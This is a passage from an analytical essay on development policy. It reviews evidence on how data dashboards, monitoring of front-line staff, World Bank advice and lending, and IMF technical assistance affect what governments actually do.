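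PayDash cost about $98,000 to develop and $36,000 a year to maintain. The researchers now estimate that its first-year benefits were more than 165 times its cost. The February 2025 draft, which put the ratio at 49, shows how they calculate it. They count extra wages paid to workers as a benefit but count only the app as a cost, although the government has to fund the wages and the workers have to earn them. PayDash was almost certainly a bargain anyway, since hiring staff to speed up payments on this scale would have cost far more.

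PayDash improved delivery, the last of the four steps from advice to results. Its information helped officials carry out a policy the government had chosen years earlier, whereas people usually think of information as a way to help ministers choose a policy.

### Checking on front-line staff

Other trials used information to put pressure on staff. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2020) studies a government programme in the Indian state of Telangana that was distributing nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. In areas chosen by lottery, officials were told that callers would phone farmers to measure how well the programme was running. This announcement reduced the number of farmers who missed their payment by 7.8%. If one farmer in ten would otherwise have missed it, that would mean about eight more farmers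 paid per thousand.

That is a small change, but the calls were cheap, at 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached farmers, according to the World Bank's *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring Impact Evaluation 2018* (2025). The calls also avoided the problem of the invented pupils, because farmers have no reason to report receiving money they did not get.

In Paraguay, the government gave phones with location tracking to agricultural extension agents, who travel around advising farmers, so that supervisors could see where they went. The trial covered 182 agents responsible for about 14,560 farmers, according to *Using GPS-enabled Cellphones to Monitor Agricultural Extension Agents in Paraguay*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. Agents with the phones visited a larger share of their farmers.

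Supervisors already knew a good deal about which agents needed watching. Before a lottery assigned the phones, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues asked supervisors which of their agents should get one first (*Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, 2021). The agents they prioritized responded more to the phones.

The value of this knowledge depends on the number of phones. Suppose a supervisor has ten agents. With a phone, five of them would each make ten more visits a month, and the other five would each make two more. If the ministry has five phones and hands them out at random, it can expect 30 extra visits. If the supervisor picks the right five agents, it gets 50. With ten phones it gets 60, and the supervisor's judgement no longer matters because every agent has a phone. Dal Bó and colleagues add that a ministry that can predict which agents will respond has less need to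 ask supervisors. Until then, a central office that replaces its supervisors' judgement with its own may be ignoring useful information.

### Absent doctors in Punjab

In the Pakistani province of Punjab, inspectors are supposed to visit every rural clinic each month. For *Data and Policy Decisions* (2020), Callen, Gulzar and colleagues sent their own staff to check without warning. Only 23% of clinics had received the required visit, and doctors were present at 24%. The health department then gave inspectors in 18 of 35 districts, chosen by lottery, a smartphone app to replace their paper forms. The app recorded the place and time of each inspection and required photographs of the staff who were there.

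After six months, 52% of clinics in the app districts had been inspected in the previous month, against about 25% elsewhere. After a year, the figures were 34% and 24%, a gap that could be due to chance. The extra inspections did not clearly improve staff attendance even while they lasted. Inspectors could report a missing doctor and ask for an explanation, but they had little power to do more.

The reports also went to an online dashboard for the senior health official in each district. As a test, the researchers had the dashboard highlight a clinic in red if an inspector found more than three of its seven staff absent. Clinics with three and four staff absent were otherwise much alike, but only those with four were highlighted. Doctors were later present at 41% of the highlighted clinics, compared with 24% of the others.

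The effect could plausibly be as small as about 2 percentage points or as large as about 34. Attendance among junior staff did not change. The officials could have counted the absentees themselves in either kind of clinic, so the red highlighting probably worked by showing busy officials where to look, much as PayDash did.

Monitoring did not work everywhere. In *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (2022), Callen, Gulzar and colleagues interviewed nearly all the senior health officials and inspectors in the province, and 40% said that a politician had interfered in the previous year when they tried to punish an employee. A government job that requires little attendance is a valuable favour for a politician to hand out, especially to a doctor who can see private patients instead. Doctors who knew their local politician personally were 18 percentage points less likely to be at work.

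Red flags raised attendance only in closely contested constituencies, and only among doctors there who lacked political connections. The same dashboard, rules and senior officials produced different results depending on who was protecting the doctor. Politically competitive places may differ in other ways, and the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise, but the interviews support the same interpretation.

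### Fingerprints in Karnataka

Spot checks in the Indian state of Karnataka had found doctors at work only 36% of the time. In 2010 the state's health department chose 140 of 322 health centres by lottery and installed fingerprint readers in them to record when staff came and went. It planned to use the records to enforce its existing rules, under which absent staff lose leave or pay.

Dhaliwal and Hanna (2016) found in *The devil is in the details* that the attendance readers raised staff presence by 15%, with most of the gain among lower-level staff and the least among doctors. Fewer babies were born underweight, so patients seem to have benefited. The government had accurate attendance data almost immediately, but the officials who could have docked pay showed little interest in it. They faced some practical obstacles, but they also feared conflict with staff and especially losing doctors.

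Dhaliwal and Hanna's working paper, *Deal with the Devil*, found that staff at the centres with attendance readers were less satisfied with their jobs, and that those centres had more trouble recruiting nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. Dhaliwal and Hanna describe an implicit deal in which the government cannot afford to pay enough to keep people in remote posts, so it lets them skip work and run private practices. More accurate attendance records threaten that deal, and staff get nothing in return.

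Karnataka later ended the programme, saving millions of dollars, according to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*. The government was acting on research, but it is less clear that the decision was right, given the healthier babies. The state might have done better to keep the readers and pay its rural doctors more.

### Who could act, and who wanted them to

Madhya Pradesh took part in the PayDash trial and ran the school improvement programme that changed nothing, so the state's general capability cannot explain the difference in results. The two programmes differed in what recipients could do with the information. A subdistrict officer who saw a late payment could approve it or call the colleague who was holding it up, then see on the next day's screen whether it had moved. Head teachers could ignore their plans without consequence. Processing a payment is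 also much simpler than teaching a child to read, which probably explains part of the difference.

Sometimes officials already know what to do and lack only the authority to do it. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab to shift decisions from monitors to the officers who buy supplies for public offices. The officers paid 9% less for goods of the same quality, and they saved more where the monitor had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. A dashboard that gave such a monitor a better view of the officers might make things worse.

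Even an official with the authority to act needs superiors who will back the decision. Punjab's senior health officials could act on the red flags where no politician was protecting the doctor. Karnataka's department had the rules, the data and the power to cut pay, but chose not to use them. Cheaper or more accurate data would have made no difference there, and an algorithm that selects taxpayers for audit would be just as useless in a tax office whose director protects them.

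Telangana fits this account less well, because officials there responded to the announcement of phone calls, before anyone had punished or rewarded them. They may have assumed that somebody senior would read the results. If nobody had read them, the effect might have faded, as the extra inspections in Punjab did within a year.

These explanations come from comparing a handful of trials that differ in country, task and technology, and nobody has run an experiment that varies support from above while holding the information constant. The sample is also favourable, because researchers can run such trials only where a government agrees to them, which usually means that someone senior wants the information or at least wants to be seen asking for it. Karnataka's government, for example, had itself asked for the fingerprint readers. Administrations where nobody is interested are missing from the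 evidence.

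## The World Bank's reports, loans and reforms

The trials of apps and inspections each covered one programme, usually for a year or two. The World Bank has advised whole governments for decades, often while lending them money, so its record covers much larger decisions. This evidence is weaker because the Bank's advice was not randomly assigned.

### What the Bank sells besides money

The World Bank calls this work advisory services and analytics. According to its *Advice and Analytics*, the work includes reports, policy notes, hands-on advice and training, all separate from loans. The Bank regularly writes five core reports for its client countries, on growth and jobs, private investment, poverty, public finance and climate. Governments can also order advice and pay for it themselves.

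In the year to June 2025 the Bank produced 872 of these products, according to the World Bank's *Strategic Resources*. It also signed 49 paid agreements with clients in 18 countries, worth $124.3 million, an average of about $2.5 million each. These clients evidently value the advice, but governments that can spend $2.5 million on it are usually not among the poorest.

The best figure for the total cost covers the fiscal years 2000 to 2006, when the Bank spent $910 million on reports and technical assistance. That was about $130 million a year and 26% of what it spent on serving countries. The figure comes from *Using Knowledge to Improve Development Effectiveness* (2008), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the board instead of to managers. For comparison, the World Bank (2024) set its whole administrative budget for fiscal 2025 at about $3.5 billion, which also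 pays the staff who prepare and supervise loans.

### What clients thought of the advice

The 2008 evaluation is still one of the most detailed studies of the Bank's advice. The evaluators surveyed Bank staff as well as officials and others who had used the advice, and reviewed 12 countries closely. Depending on the objective, 65% to 80% of users in client countries said the work had met it to an average extent or better. Among Bank staff who used the work to prepare loans and country strategies, 74% to 87% said so.

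"Average or better" is a low bar, and the people who answered had all used the work. The Bretton Woods Project, a critic of the Bank, called the evaluation a limited review in *IEG evaluation of World Bank TA limited* (2008). But the evaluation did include a question about what would have happened without the Bank's advice. In most of the 12 countries, people said the advice had made a difference to reforms. Some thought the reforms would not have happened without it, and others thought they would have been slower or worse. In two countries, most said it had made no difference.

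The advice worked less well in low-capacity states and after conflicts, where officials could not absorb all the reports the Bank produced. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, several reports had little effect because the government had limited capacity and the Bank had not worked closely enough with it. A few other reports there did very well after close collaboration. This evidence fits the prediction that good advice helps governments more when they already work well, but it is based on people's opinions of the advice.

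The Bank also spent less on each report for the poorest countries than for middle-income ones. Since better reports cost more, the evaluators recommended writing fewer reports and funding each one properly, which would also leave officials with less to read.

Two examples show what the evaluators thought good advice looked like, and in both the government wanted the help and could use it. In 1996 Vietnam's government supplied only data for the Bank's review of its public spending. By 2005 officials were writing the review as equal partners with the Bank, and the reviews had helped shape a law that made the budget more transparent. In 2006 Mauritius asked for help with trade reform. Within two months a Bank team had analysed the options and estimated what adjustment would cost, and the government adopted many of its recommendations after long internal debate.

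Peru shows that advice may have no effect until the government changes. The Bank's strategy for developing the rural highlands had little influence until a new government took office, four years after the strategy was finished. A study that followed the report for only two or three years would have recorded a failure. Supporters of advice can fairly say that many unused reports could still be used later, but a report can also go out of date before then.

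Clients in both rich and poor countries preferred technical assistance to reports, just as the Brazilian officials offered more for practical advice than for a study's result. But the Bank's internal incentives favoured lending over advice and reports over technical assistance.

The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group later studied nine countries where advice mattered more than loans, and presented that work alongside its 2008 findings. *Knowledge-Based Country Programs* (2013) covers mostly middle-income and richer countries such as Chile, Kuwait and China, which had drawn on the Bank's economists since the early 1980s. The Bank did best when it worked on a specific sector, adapted foreign practice to local conditions and recommended steps that the country's administration and politics allowed. This requires someone who knows the country well, but not a brilliant economist. The evaluation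 provides little evidence about weak governments, because few were in the sample.

### Reports that nobody downloads

Some of the Bank's reports reach few readers. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) counted downloads and citations of the Bank's policy reports from July 2008 to June 2012. More than 31% had never been downloaded, and almost 87% had never been cited. About 13% had at least 250 downloads. More expensive reports covering several sectors did better, as did reports on large middle-income countries.

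The Bank has a reasonable defence, because officials usually receive a report by email or in a meeting and don't need to download it. According to a World Bank blog post, the clients who commission the reports do read them, and most government counterparts in a survey considered them effective.

The defence that many reports were not meant for a wide audience explains the lack of downloads better than the lack of citations. Doemeland and Trevino report in their abstract that about 49% of the reports had the stated aim of informing public debate or influencing the development community. In principle, every report that was never downloaded could be among the other 51%. But 87% of reports were never cited, so at least 36% of all reports, or nearly three-quarters of those with a public aim, had such an aim and no citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, since ministers and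 journalists rarely cite sources formally, but a report meant to shape a debate should usually leave some trace in it.

Reports have become much cheaper to write since then, and AI will make them even cheaper. If the Bank already produces more reports than its clients can absorb, writing more will help little. AI may be more useful for finding the right page of an existing report, translating it and answering officials' questions about it. In 2008 the evaluators found that slow or poor translation had undermined several reports in French-speaking West Africa and Latin America. In one country, translation took so long that the documents had lost much of their value by the time officials could read them.

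### Analysis that improves the Bank's own projects

Advice can also improve the lender's own work, even when it doesn't persuade a minister. In *Does Economic Analysis Improve the Quality of Foreign Assistance?* (1998), Klaus Deininger, Lyn Squire and Swati Basu found that the Bank's projects did better in countries where its staff had previously done more analysis. They estimated that the gains were worth several times the cost of the extra staff time.

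Bank staff do more analysis in some countries than in others, partly because some governments welcome it, and those governments may also run projects better. Deininger and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries but could not rule this out. The 2008 evaluation found that loans were better designed when the Bank had relevant reports to draw on, but the evaluators had too few years of data to tell whether better design led to better results. They also concluded that the reports helped countries more through the Bank's lending than by influencing governments directly.

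This is a more modest route to growth than an AI finance minister, but it avoids one of the four steps from advice to results. A lender that learns which kind of irrigation scheme fails can stop financing it without convincing the ministry that another kind would be better. The ministry still has to run whatever scheme the lender finances.

The Center for Global Development has argued that the Bank should use evidence more routinely in its lending decisions, and that operations staff should lead this work with support from the research department. Good studies may never change a loan if the people who design loans have no reason to read them.

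### Whom officials say they listen to

For *Listening to Leaders* (Custer, Rice and colleagues, 2015), AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, surveyed nearly 6,750 policymakers and practitioners in 126 low- and middle-income countries. Respondents rated the foreign governments and organisations they had worked with on how useful their advice was, how much they influenced the choice of reforms, and how much they helped to carry reforms out. On average, international organisations scored higher than individual donor governments on all three, and the World Bank was among the most influential.

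The Bank again ranked near the top in the 2020 round. However, most people invited to the 2015 survey did not answer, and those who did may have been more interested in foreign advice than their colleagues were. The Bank can also get civil service reform onto a government's list of priorities without the civil service changing, so influence on the agenda does not guarantee influence on results.

In the 2015 survey, donors that gave a larger share of their aid as technical assistance scored lower on usefulness, influence and help with reform. The World Bank's clients told its evaluators that they preferred technical assistance to reports, but they were comparing two kinds of help from one organisation they rated highly, while AidData compared donors with each other. Some donors spend much of their technical assistance on their own consultants, whom the government may not have asked for. The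 survey result is a correlation across a limited number of donors, so it cannot show that technical assistance caused the lower scores.

### Better accounts, but the same civil service

According to the Independent Evaluation Group's 2008 *Evaluation of World Bank Support for Public Sector Reform*, the Bank was by then devoting about a fifth of its lending and advice to reforming central governments. Because this support combined loans with technical assistance, it shows better than the reports alone what the Bank can achieve inside an administration.

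Results depended heavily on the kind of reform. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Public Sector Reform* (2008) found that public financial management, tax administration and transparency usually improved in countries that borrowed for them, but that the civil service usually did not improve. Anti-corruption laws and commissions rarely succeeded, because they often lacked support from political elites and the courts. Middle-income borrowers improved more often than low-income ones, which usually needed the improvement more.

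One explanation is that civil service reform needs the cooperation of many more people than budget reform. A finance ministry can change how it prepares its budget with a few dozen trained staff and a computer system, and the minister gains more control over spending. A civil service reform may cut jobs, freeze pay or end appointments by favour, so thousands of people lose out and politicians lose a way to reward supporters. On this view, the Bank's advice could be equally good in both fields and still succeed only in budgeting.

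Some of the gap may come from how people measure improvement. Budget laws and accounting systems are easier to rate than the daily work of civil servants, so a reform that exists mainly on paper can earn credit, as Mozambique's did. The Bank's evaluators also compared countries before and after they borrowed, and some would have improved anyway. Even so, the Bank's results varied between parts of the same government, which general differences between countries cannot easily explain.

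### Paying for the reforms that advice did not achieve

When a government ignores good advice, a lender can require it to change certain policies to receive a loan or grant, a practice called conditionality. The Bank began lending this way on a large scale in the 1980s with structural adjustment loans, given in return for reforms such as lower tariffs and smaller budget deficits.

The model of a leader's choice shows how this could work and why it often fails. A fully informed leader who puts a weight (α) of 0.1 on the public benefit still prefers the present policy, which scores 5, to the reform, which scores 2. Suppose a lender offers a loan worth 4 to the leader. If the leader can get the loan only by reforming, the reform's score rises to 6 and the leader chooses it.

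But the leader may expect the lender to pay even if the government breaks its promise. Let *q* be the chance that the lender refuses. Keeping the old policy is then worth 5 + 4 × (1 − *q*) on average, so this leader reforms only if *q* is above 75%. If α is 0.2, the reform scores 4 without the loan, and *q* only has to be above 25%. If α is 0.3, the lender pays for a reform that would have happened without the loan.

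Lenders have found it hard to make *q* high. Their staff have reasons to keep lending, the government may need new money to repay old loans, and refusing to pay can hurt poor people. Paul Collier wrote in *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997) that Kenya's government had sold the same farming reform to the Bank four times in fifteen years. Jakob Svensson argued in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It* (2003) that donors nearly always pay out the money they have set aside for a country, however well its government has performed. A government can also satisfy the lender by adopting a reform on paper without carrying it out.

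In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied which adjustment loans worked, using the Bank's own evaluators' verdicts on more than 200 programmes. A few facts about a country's politics correctly predicted the verdict about 75% of the time. Programmes did better under elected governments and in politically stable countries, and worse under long-serving leaders.

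This is a modest improvement on always guessing success, which would have been right for the roughly two-thirds of programmes that succeeded. Knowing the politics corrected perhaps a quarter of the wrong guesses.

Dollar and Svensson's other result matters more for advisers. They found no relationship between a programme's success and the things the Bank controlled, such as how much time its staff spent preparing and supervising it, or how many conditions it set. Staff spend extra time on programmes that are in trouble, so a simple comparison makes supervision look harmful. Dollar and Svensson corrected for this and still found no effect. They concluded that the Bank cannot make governments want to reform, so it should look for ones that already do. Development economists call a government's own commitment to a reform "ownership".

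Staff time and the number of conditions measure the amount of work the Bank did, without showing its quality. The 2008 evaluation found that good analysis improves the design of loans. This is compatible with Dollar and Svensson's result if extra weeks of work by a mediocre economist add nothing.

Lodewijk Smets and Stephen Knack reached a more favourable conclusion in *World Bank Lending and the Quality of Economic Policy* (2014). They compared the number of loans each country had received for improving economic policy with its score for the quality of that policy. Scores rose with the number of loans, though each additional loan helped less than the one before. More loan conditions also helped up to a point, after which adding more may have made policy worse.

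The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Dollar and Svensson compared programmes with one another, so their results would not show a small benefit that all the programmes shared. Smets and Knack asked whether countries with more loans ended up with better policy. They also left out loans that were not for economic policy, such as those for school reform. Earlier studies had included these loans, which would hide an effect on economic policy. The Bank has changed its methods too, and since the mid-2000s it has mostly paid after a government has taken the agreed steps. This solves part of the problem with *q*, although a government can still reverse a reform once it has the money.

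The main doubt about Smets and Knack's result is that countries do not receive loans at random. In a hypothetical group of 40 governments, 20 already intend to reform and will raise their policy score by 0.4 points with or without a loan, while the other 20 will not change. If the Bank prefers reformers and lends to 15 of them and 5 of the others, the average borrower's score rises by 0.3 points and the average non-borrower's by 0.1. Lending then appears to add 0.2 points even though it did nothing. The bias would go the other way if governments mostly borrowed in a crisis, when their policies were getting worse. Smets and Knack used statistical methods to reduce such biases, but these methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

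Their measure of good policy also comes from the Bank, whose staff score each country every year. Staff who have just negotiated a reform may think better of the country's policy, and may give credit for a new law before anyone knows whether officials follow it. The loans probably help governments already inclined to reform that need money or political cover. There is much less reason to think they persuade other governments to reform.

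### What the Bank's ratings can show

Much of this evidence depends on the Bank's own ratings. When a project ends, Bank staff write a report on how it went. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then checks the report and rates the project on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The group's yearly account of overall results, *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2025), draws mainly on these checks.

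The evaluators have some independence and have published many findings that managers did not welcome, but they now see few projects for themselves. In fiscal 2022 they made in-depth assessments, which involve fieldwork, of 33 projects, equal to 14% of those they reviewed. By fiscal 2025 the number had fallen to 6, or 3%, and the group has since stopped making them, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*. It is replacing them with field studies of groups of similar projects. Most project ratings therefore depend on evidence that the project's own staff chose to include.

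A rating also measures a project against its own objectives. A road project that promises 100 kilometres and builds 100 may earn a better rating than one that promises 300 and builds 200. Staff can respond by promising less. In the World Bank's *The WBG Knowledge Bank* (2025), a set of slides for its staff, managers listed a culture of "under promise, overdeliver" among the problems they wanted to fix.

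The newest average ratings may fall as more evaluations come in. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025* (2025), a plan for that year's review, notes that projects evaluated quickly tend to score higher than those that wait longer. The average for projects that closed in fiscal 2019 fell from 4.1 points to 4.0 as the slower evaluations came in. The evaluators also warn that better ratings do not show that a country is doing better, because many other things affect its progress.

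These weaknesses matter less when researchers compare projects with each other. Dollar and Svensson's comparison still works if evaluators are equally generous to every government. It would mislead if they were more generous to some, for instance because a newly elected reformer made a better impression than an old autocrat with the same results.

The Bank has no such rating system for its advice. In 2008 the evaluators complained that it had a framework for tracking the results of its advice but did not enforce it, and asked it to collect regular feedback from clients. In their plan for the 2025 review, they wrote that the Bank still lacked a framework for evaluating this work. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the Bank Group that works with private companies, has systematically evaluated its own advisory projects since 2008. In another paper, on that experience, the Independent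 Evaluation Group acknowledges that the effects of advice are often intangible or hard to measure.

The 2025 review aimed to reduce this gap by examining how governments had used the Bank's advice. It would draw on 5,720 activities in individual countries that had started since fiscal 2017 and finished by June 2025. For a sample of these, evaluators planned to use AI to search the summaries that staff had written, though they expected some summaries to contain no evidence of whether anyone had used the advice.

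### The 2025 and 2026 reorganisation

The Bank has since reorganised how it produces knowledge. In October 2025 its managers told staff that its expertise was scattered across separate institutions, that front-line staff did not all have the latest knowledge, and that few had much incentive to share what they knew. The managers planned to merge the teams from January 2026 into five departments, for people, prosperity, planet, infrastructure, and digital and AI. In each, some staff would work on policy and regulation and others on spreading projects that had worked. The plan also included two AI-powered platforms, one for knowledge and one for data, and changes to personnel and budget rules by July 2026.

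The World Bank (2025) appointed Paschal Donohoe, who was Ireland's finance minister and president of the group of eurozone finance ministers, to lead this work. Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, described the change as a move from rewarding production to rewarding impact, according to Devex's *The inside scoop on the World Bank's internal restructuring plan*. Paul Cadario, a former Bank director, told GlobalCapital (*Banga's One World Bank*) that earlier reorganisations since the 1970s had failed or met quiet resistance, and that people had returned to their old ways after five years.

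To reward impact, the Bank needs to measure the impact of its advice, which it has not been able to do so far. Over three years from 2025, it also plans to base two-thirds of its operations staff in the regions they serve. This less prominent plan fits the 2008 findings better. The evaluators found that advice worked best when staff collaborated closely with officials and kept following up after delivering a report, and both are easier from an office in the country.

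## The IMF's technical assistance and policy advice

The World Bank still has no reliable way to tell how often governments use its advice. The IMF, which monitors its members' finances and lends to those in trouble, has tried to count how often they use its own. It advises governments through three channels. In surveillance, a team of economists reviews a member's economy, usually every year, discusses it with officials and writes a report whose recommendations the government is free to ignore. When the IMF lends, it sets conditions, as the Bank does. The third channel is capacity development, which combines technical assistance and training. For example, an expert might help a tax office choose which firms to audit. Capacity development takes about a third of the IMF's administrative budget and goes mainly to poor and middle-income countries, according to *The IMF and Capacity Development*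 (2022), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from the IMF's management.

### How often governments follow the yearly reviews

A background paper for the IMF's *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* followed up 2,449 recommendations that the IMF's yearly reports had made to 50 countries between 2014 and 2018. Governments had carried out 6% of them fully and 48% partly, for a total of 54%. They had not carried out 25%, and the reports did not track the other 21%. Excluding the untracked recommendations, governments had acted at least partly on 68%. IMF staff treat the 54% as a minimum, since some reforms take many years. They also warn that carrying out half of an ambitious reform can be worth more than completing a trivial one.

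Governments also carry out recommendations that they would have followed anyway. Staff recorded each government's first reaction to each piece of advice, and more than 40% of the advice that governments carried out was already in their plans. The paper breaks down these reactions by outcome. The table reverses this to show how likely governments were to act after each reaction, and its last column leaves out untracked recommendations.

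| Government's first reaction | Share of all recommendations | Carried out at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Already in its plans | 28% | 87% |
| Agreed | 23% | 62% |
| Disagreed | 8% | 38% |
| Not recorded | 37% | 60% |

The rest are a few recommendations that governments accepted only in part. Advice that matched existing plans accounts for 23 of the 54 percentage points. The other 31 points are roughly the most that the advice could have changed, unless earlier advice had put some of the reforms into those plans. Among the recommendations that staff tracked, governments failed to act on more than a third of those they agreed with but had not already planned.

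The paper's examples of advice that governments did not fully carry out match the steps from advice to results. The Dutch government did not believe that it had money to spare, as the IMF claimed. Poland's government admitted that more changes to taxes and pensions would be politically difficult before the 2019 elections. Vietnam's central bank had to build up several institutions before it could stop steering the economy through credit targets. When the IMF surveyed officials and its own board members, both groups named disagreement with the advice and too little attention to politics as the main obstacles.

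Governments agree with IMF advice much more often than they act on it. To measure agreement, IMF staff trained a language model on the paragraphs of the yearly reports that describe the government's views. They found that governments agreed with the advice about 75% of the time between 2000 and 2018. The model classified about 81% of paragraphs correctly. However, IMF staff write those paragraphs, and officials have reasons to be polite to an institution they may need to borrow from.

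### Rich and poor, borrowers and others

The summary of the 2021 paper describes the IMF's influence as strongest in low-income countries, which is true of what officials said in surveys and in the yearly reports. But the main text reports that rich and middle-income countries carried out slightly more of the advice, and suggests that poorer governments had less administrative capacity. Governments of poor countries therefore seem to agree with the advice more but carry out slightly less of it, as they would if carrying it out were a bigger obstacle for them than being persuaded by it.

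Similarly, governments agreed more with the IMF's yearly advice while they had a loan programme than before or after it, but members with programmes did not carry out significantly more of the advice than members without them. Borrowers may have agreed more out of politeness. They may also have been in deeper trouble, and might have carried out even less of the advice without the loan.

*The IMF's Fiscal Policy Advice to Low-Income Countries* (De Lannoy and Lane, 2025) examines advice on taxes, spending and debt from 2008 to 2023. Governments had made significant progress on 20% of it and some progress on 60%. The combined 80% is well above the 54% in the earlier study, but the two figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's o1 model rated the progress from tables in the yearly reports, and "some progress" can mean very little. It is also hard to separate the effect of the advice from that of loan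 conditions, because more than half of the low-income countries that had IMF programmes spent about half the period or longer under them. De Lannoy and Lane attribute the uneven follow-through mainly to politics.

Officials in poorer countries are more likely to report that their governments follow IMF advice. A survey for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IEO Evaluation of the IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* asked 90 officials whether their government had acted on the IMF's short-term budget advice at least half the time. In rich countries 39% said yes, compared with 58% in middle-income and 77% in low-income ones. Excluding the many officials who could not say, the figures are 53%, 91% and 83%, so middle-income countries rank highest. Only 13 of the officials came from low-income countries, and officials whose governments follow the advice may have been more willing to answer.

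Public debt is a better test because it does not depend on what anyone says they did. The IMF has steadily advised poor and middle-income countries to reduce their deficits over the medium term, and 73% of officials said their government had agreed with the medium-term advice at least half the time. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Bilateral Surveillance*, a chapter of the same evaluation, reports that debt in low-income countries has risen steadily relative to the size of the economy since 2012. The chapter gives several causes other than governments ignoring the advice, including economic shocks, slow growth and shrinking aid. Some governments may have followed much of the advice and still ended up with more debt.

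### How the IMF judges its technical assistance

The 2022 evaluation of capacity development covered 2012 to 2020 and was largely favourable. Governments and donors considered the IMF's work to be of the highest technical quality in its core fields, and the evaluators judged it "broadly effective" in a wide range of countries. They named country ownership as "the key determinant" of success, which agrees with Dollar and Svensson's findings on the World Bank's adjustment loans.

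The IMF had done little to measure ownership, meaning a government's commitment to a project, or to find out what produces it. Governments did not have to sign a project's terms of reference or promise staff time to it. If people judge a government's commitment only after seeing how the project turned out, they can use ownership to explain any result but not to predict one.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that the IMF had not tried to measure whether the organisations it helped, such as tax offices, were becoming more capable. The evaluators said objective assessment was difficult, and their favourable verdict relies a good deal on the opinions of people who gave, funded or received the help.

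The evaluators also examined individual countries and found that loans could get in the way of technical assistance. In some countries the two worked well together because the government was committed to the programme. In others, the loan timetable required reforms before the government had time to make them its own, or the loan conditions included what the technical experts had recommended. The evaluators reported concerns that this could damage the experts' standing as trusted advisers. Tax officials have good reason not to admit problems if they expect those admissions to lead to loan conditions.

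The IMF's help with fiscal rules, which legally limit a government's deficit or debt, is one example of its mixed results. Between 2010 and 2014 the IMF helped Jamaica design a framework that the government then implemented successfully. The Bahamas adopted a law that differed from the experts' recommendations. Sierra Leone received four reports on budget management and fiscal rules between 2012 and 2014, but the reform that followed did not meet the IMF's own definition of a fiscal rule. The IMF gave low-income countries much less help in this field than middle-income ones. The evaluators suggest that this may reflect doubts about enforcement, a shortage of people to staff the new institutions, or a lack of interest among donors.

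In their *Recommendations*, the evaluators wrote that capacity development has an "effective second-class status" inside the IMF, where staff see surveillance and lending as better for their careers. They proposed that governments sign off on the terms of each project and commit some of their own resources to it, and that the IMF look for ways to measure governments' ownership of projects.

The managing director supported most of these proposals, and in April 2024 the board discussed a new strategy, the *Review of the Fund's Capacity Development Strategy* (2024), which aims to make the work more flexible, better integrated with the other two channels and better tailored to each country. Progress on evaluators' recommendations in general has been slower. A 2026 progress report by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that, by late 2025, staff had completed 24 of the 48 actions then under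 review, which managers had promised in response to evaluations. Governments seem to follow the IMF's advice at a similar rate, though the two figures measure different things.

### Technical assistance and tax revenue

Tax revenue offers a way to test technical assistance without asking anyone's opinion, because much of the IMF's help aims to raise it. The IMF economists Chami, Darkey and Williams (2021), in *A Time to Build*, compared 115 countries from 2000 to 2018. They measured assistance in years of expert work, counting 240 working days as a year, and averaged the data over five-year periods to smooth out booms and recessions. In simplified form, their model is

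tax share = country's own level + β × (earlier assistance) + θ × (other influences),

where the tax share is tax revenue as a percentage of national income and the other influences include income per person, trade and corruption. Because each country has its own level, β does not depend on lasting differences between, say, Rwanda and Haiti. It depends on whether a country's tax share rose after it had received more help than it usually did.

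The estimates of β were positive. In a second model, which uses yearly data to estimate long-run effects, 10% more assistance is associated with a tax share about 0.4% higher across all countries and 1.2% higher in low-income ones. These are percentages of the tax share itself, so a low-income country that collected 12% of national income in tax would collect about 12.14%.

This estimate implies a very large return. Suppose a country has a national income of $20 billion, collects 12% of it in taxes and has the help of one full-time expert. Ten percent more help is 24 working days a year, and 1.2% more revenue is about $29 million a year, so each extra day would bring in about $1.2 million. A good tax expert can be worth many times their salary, but probably not that much, so the estimate may well reflect something else.

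The most likely alternative explanation is the government's own determination to collect more tax. A new finance minister with that aim may both ask the IMF for experts and start auditing powerful firms, and revenue would then rise after the experts arrived even if they had achieved nothing. Country fixed effects account for governments that are always determined, but not for those that have recently become so. Using the previous period's assistance helps only if the minister's determination does not last.

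Chami and colleagues tried to solve this with instrumental variables. The method requires something that brings a country more assistance but affects its taxes in no other way. They used membership of one of the IMF's regional technical assistance centres, participation in an IMF loan programme and past values of the tax share. Participation in a loan programme is a poor instrument, because IMF loans often require governments to raise revenue, and *A Time to Build* cites a study that found such conditions worked. The tax share in one period also affects the next for many reasons besides assistance. Chami and colleagues acknowledge that "sharper instruments" may exist.

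The result for low-income countries is the weakest. It rests on 19 countries, and the same model implies that their tax share falls as they get richer, the opposite of the full-sample result. The simpler model has data for only 13 low-income countries, and its estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Assistance probably does raise revenue where a government wants it to, but nobody knows by how much. The IMF could find out more by choosing by lottery which countries to help first when it has more requests than experts.

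### When the IMF's own analysis was wrong

Governments are sometimes right to ignore the IMF's advice. The IMF urged governments to spend more during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, then shifted in 2010 and 2011 towards advising them to cut deficits. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025) describes that shift as premature, because growth was still weak and governments could borrow cheaply.

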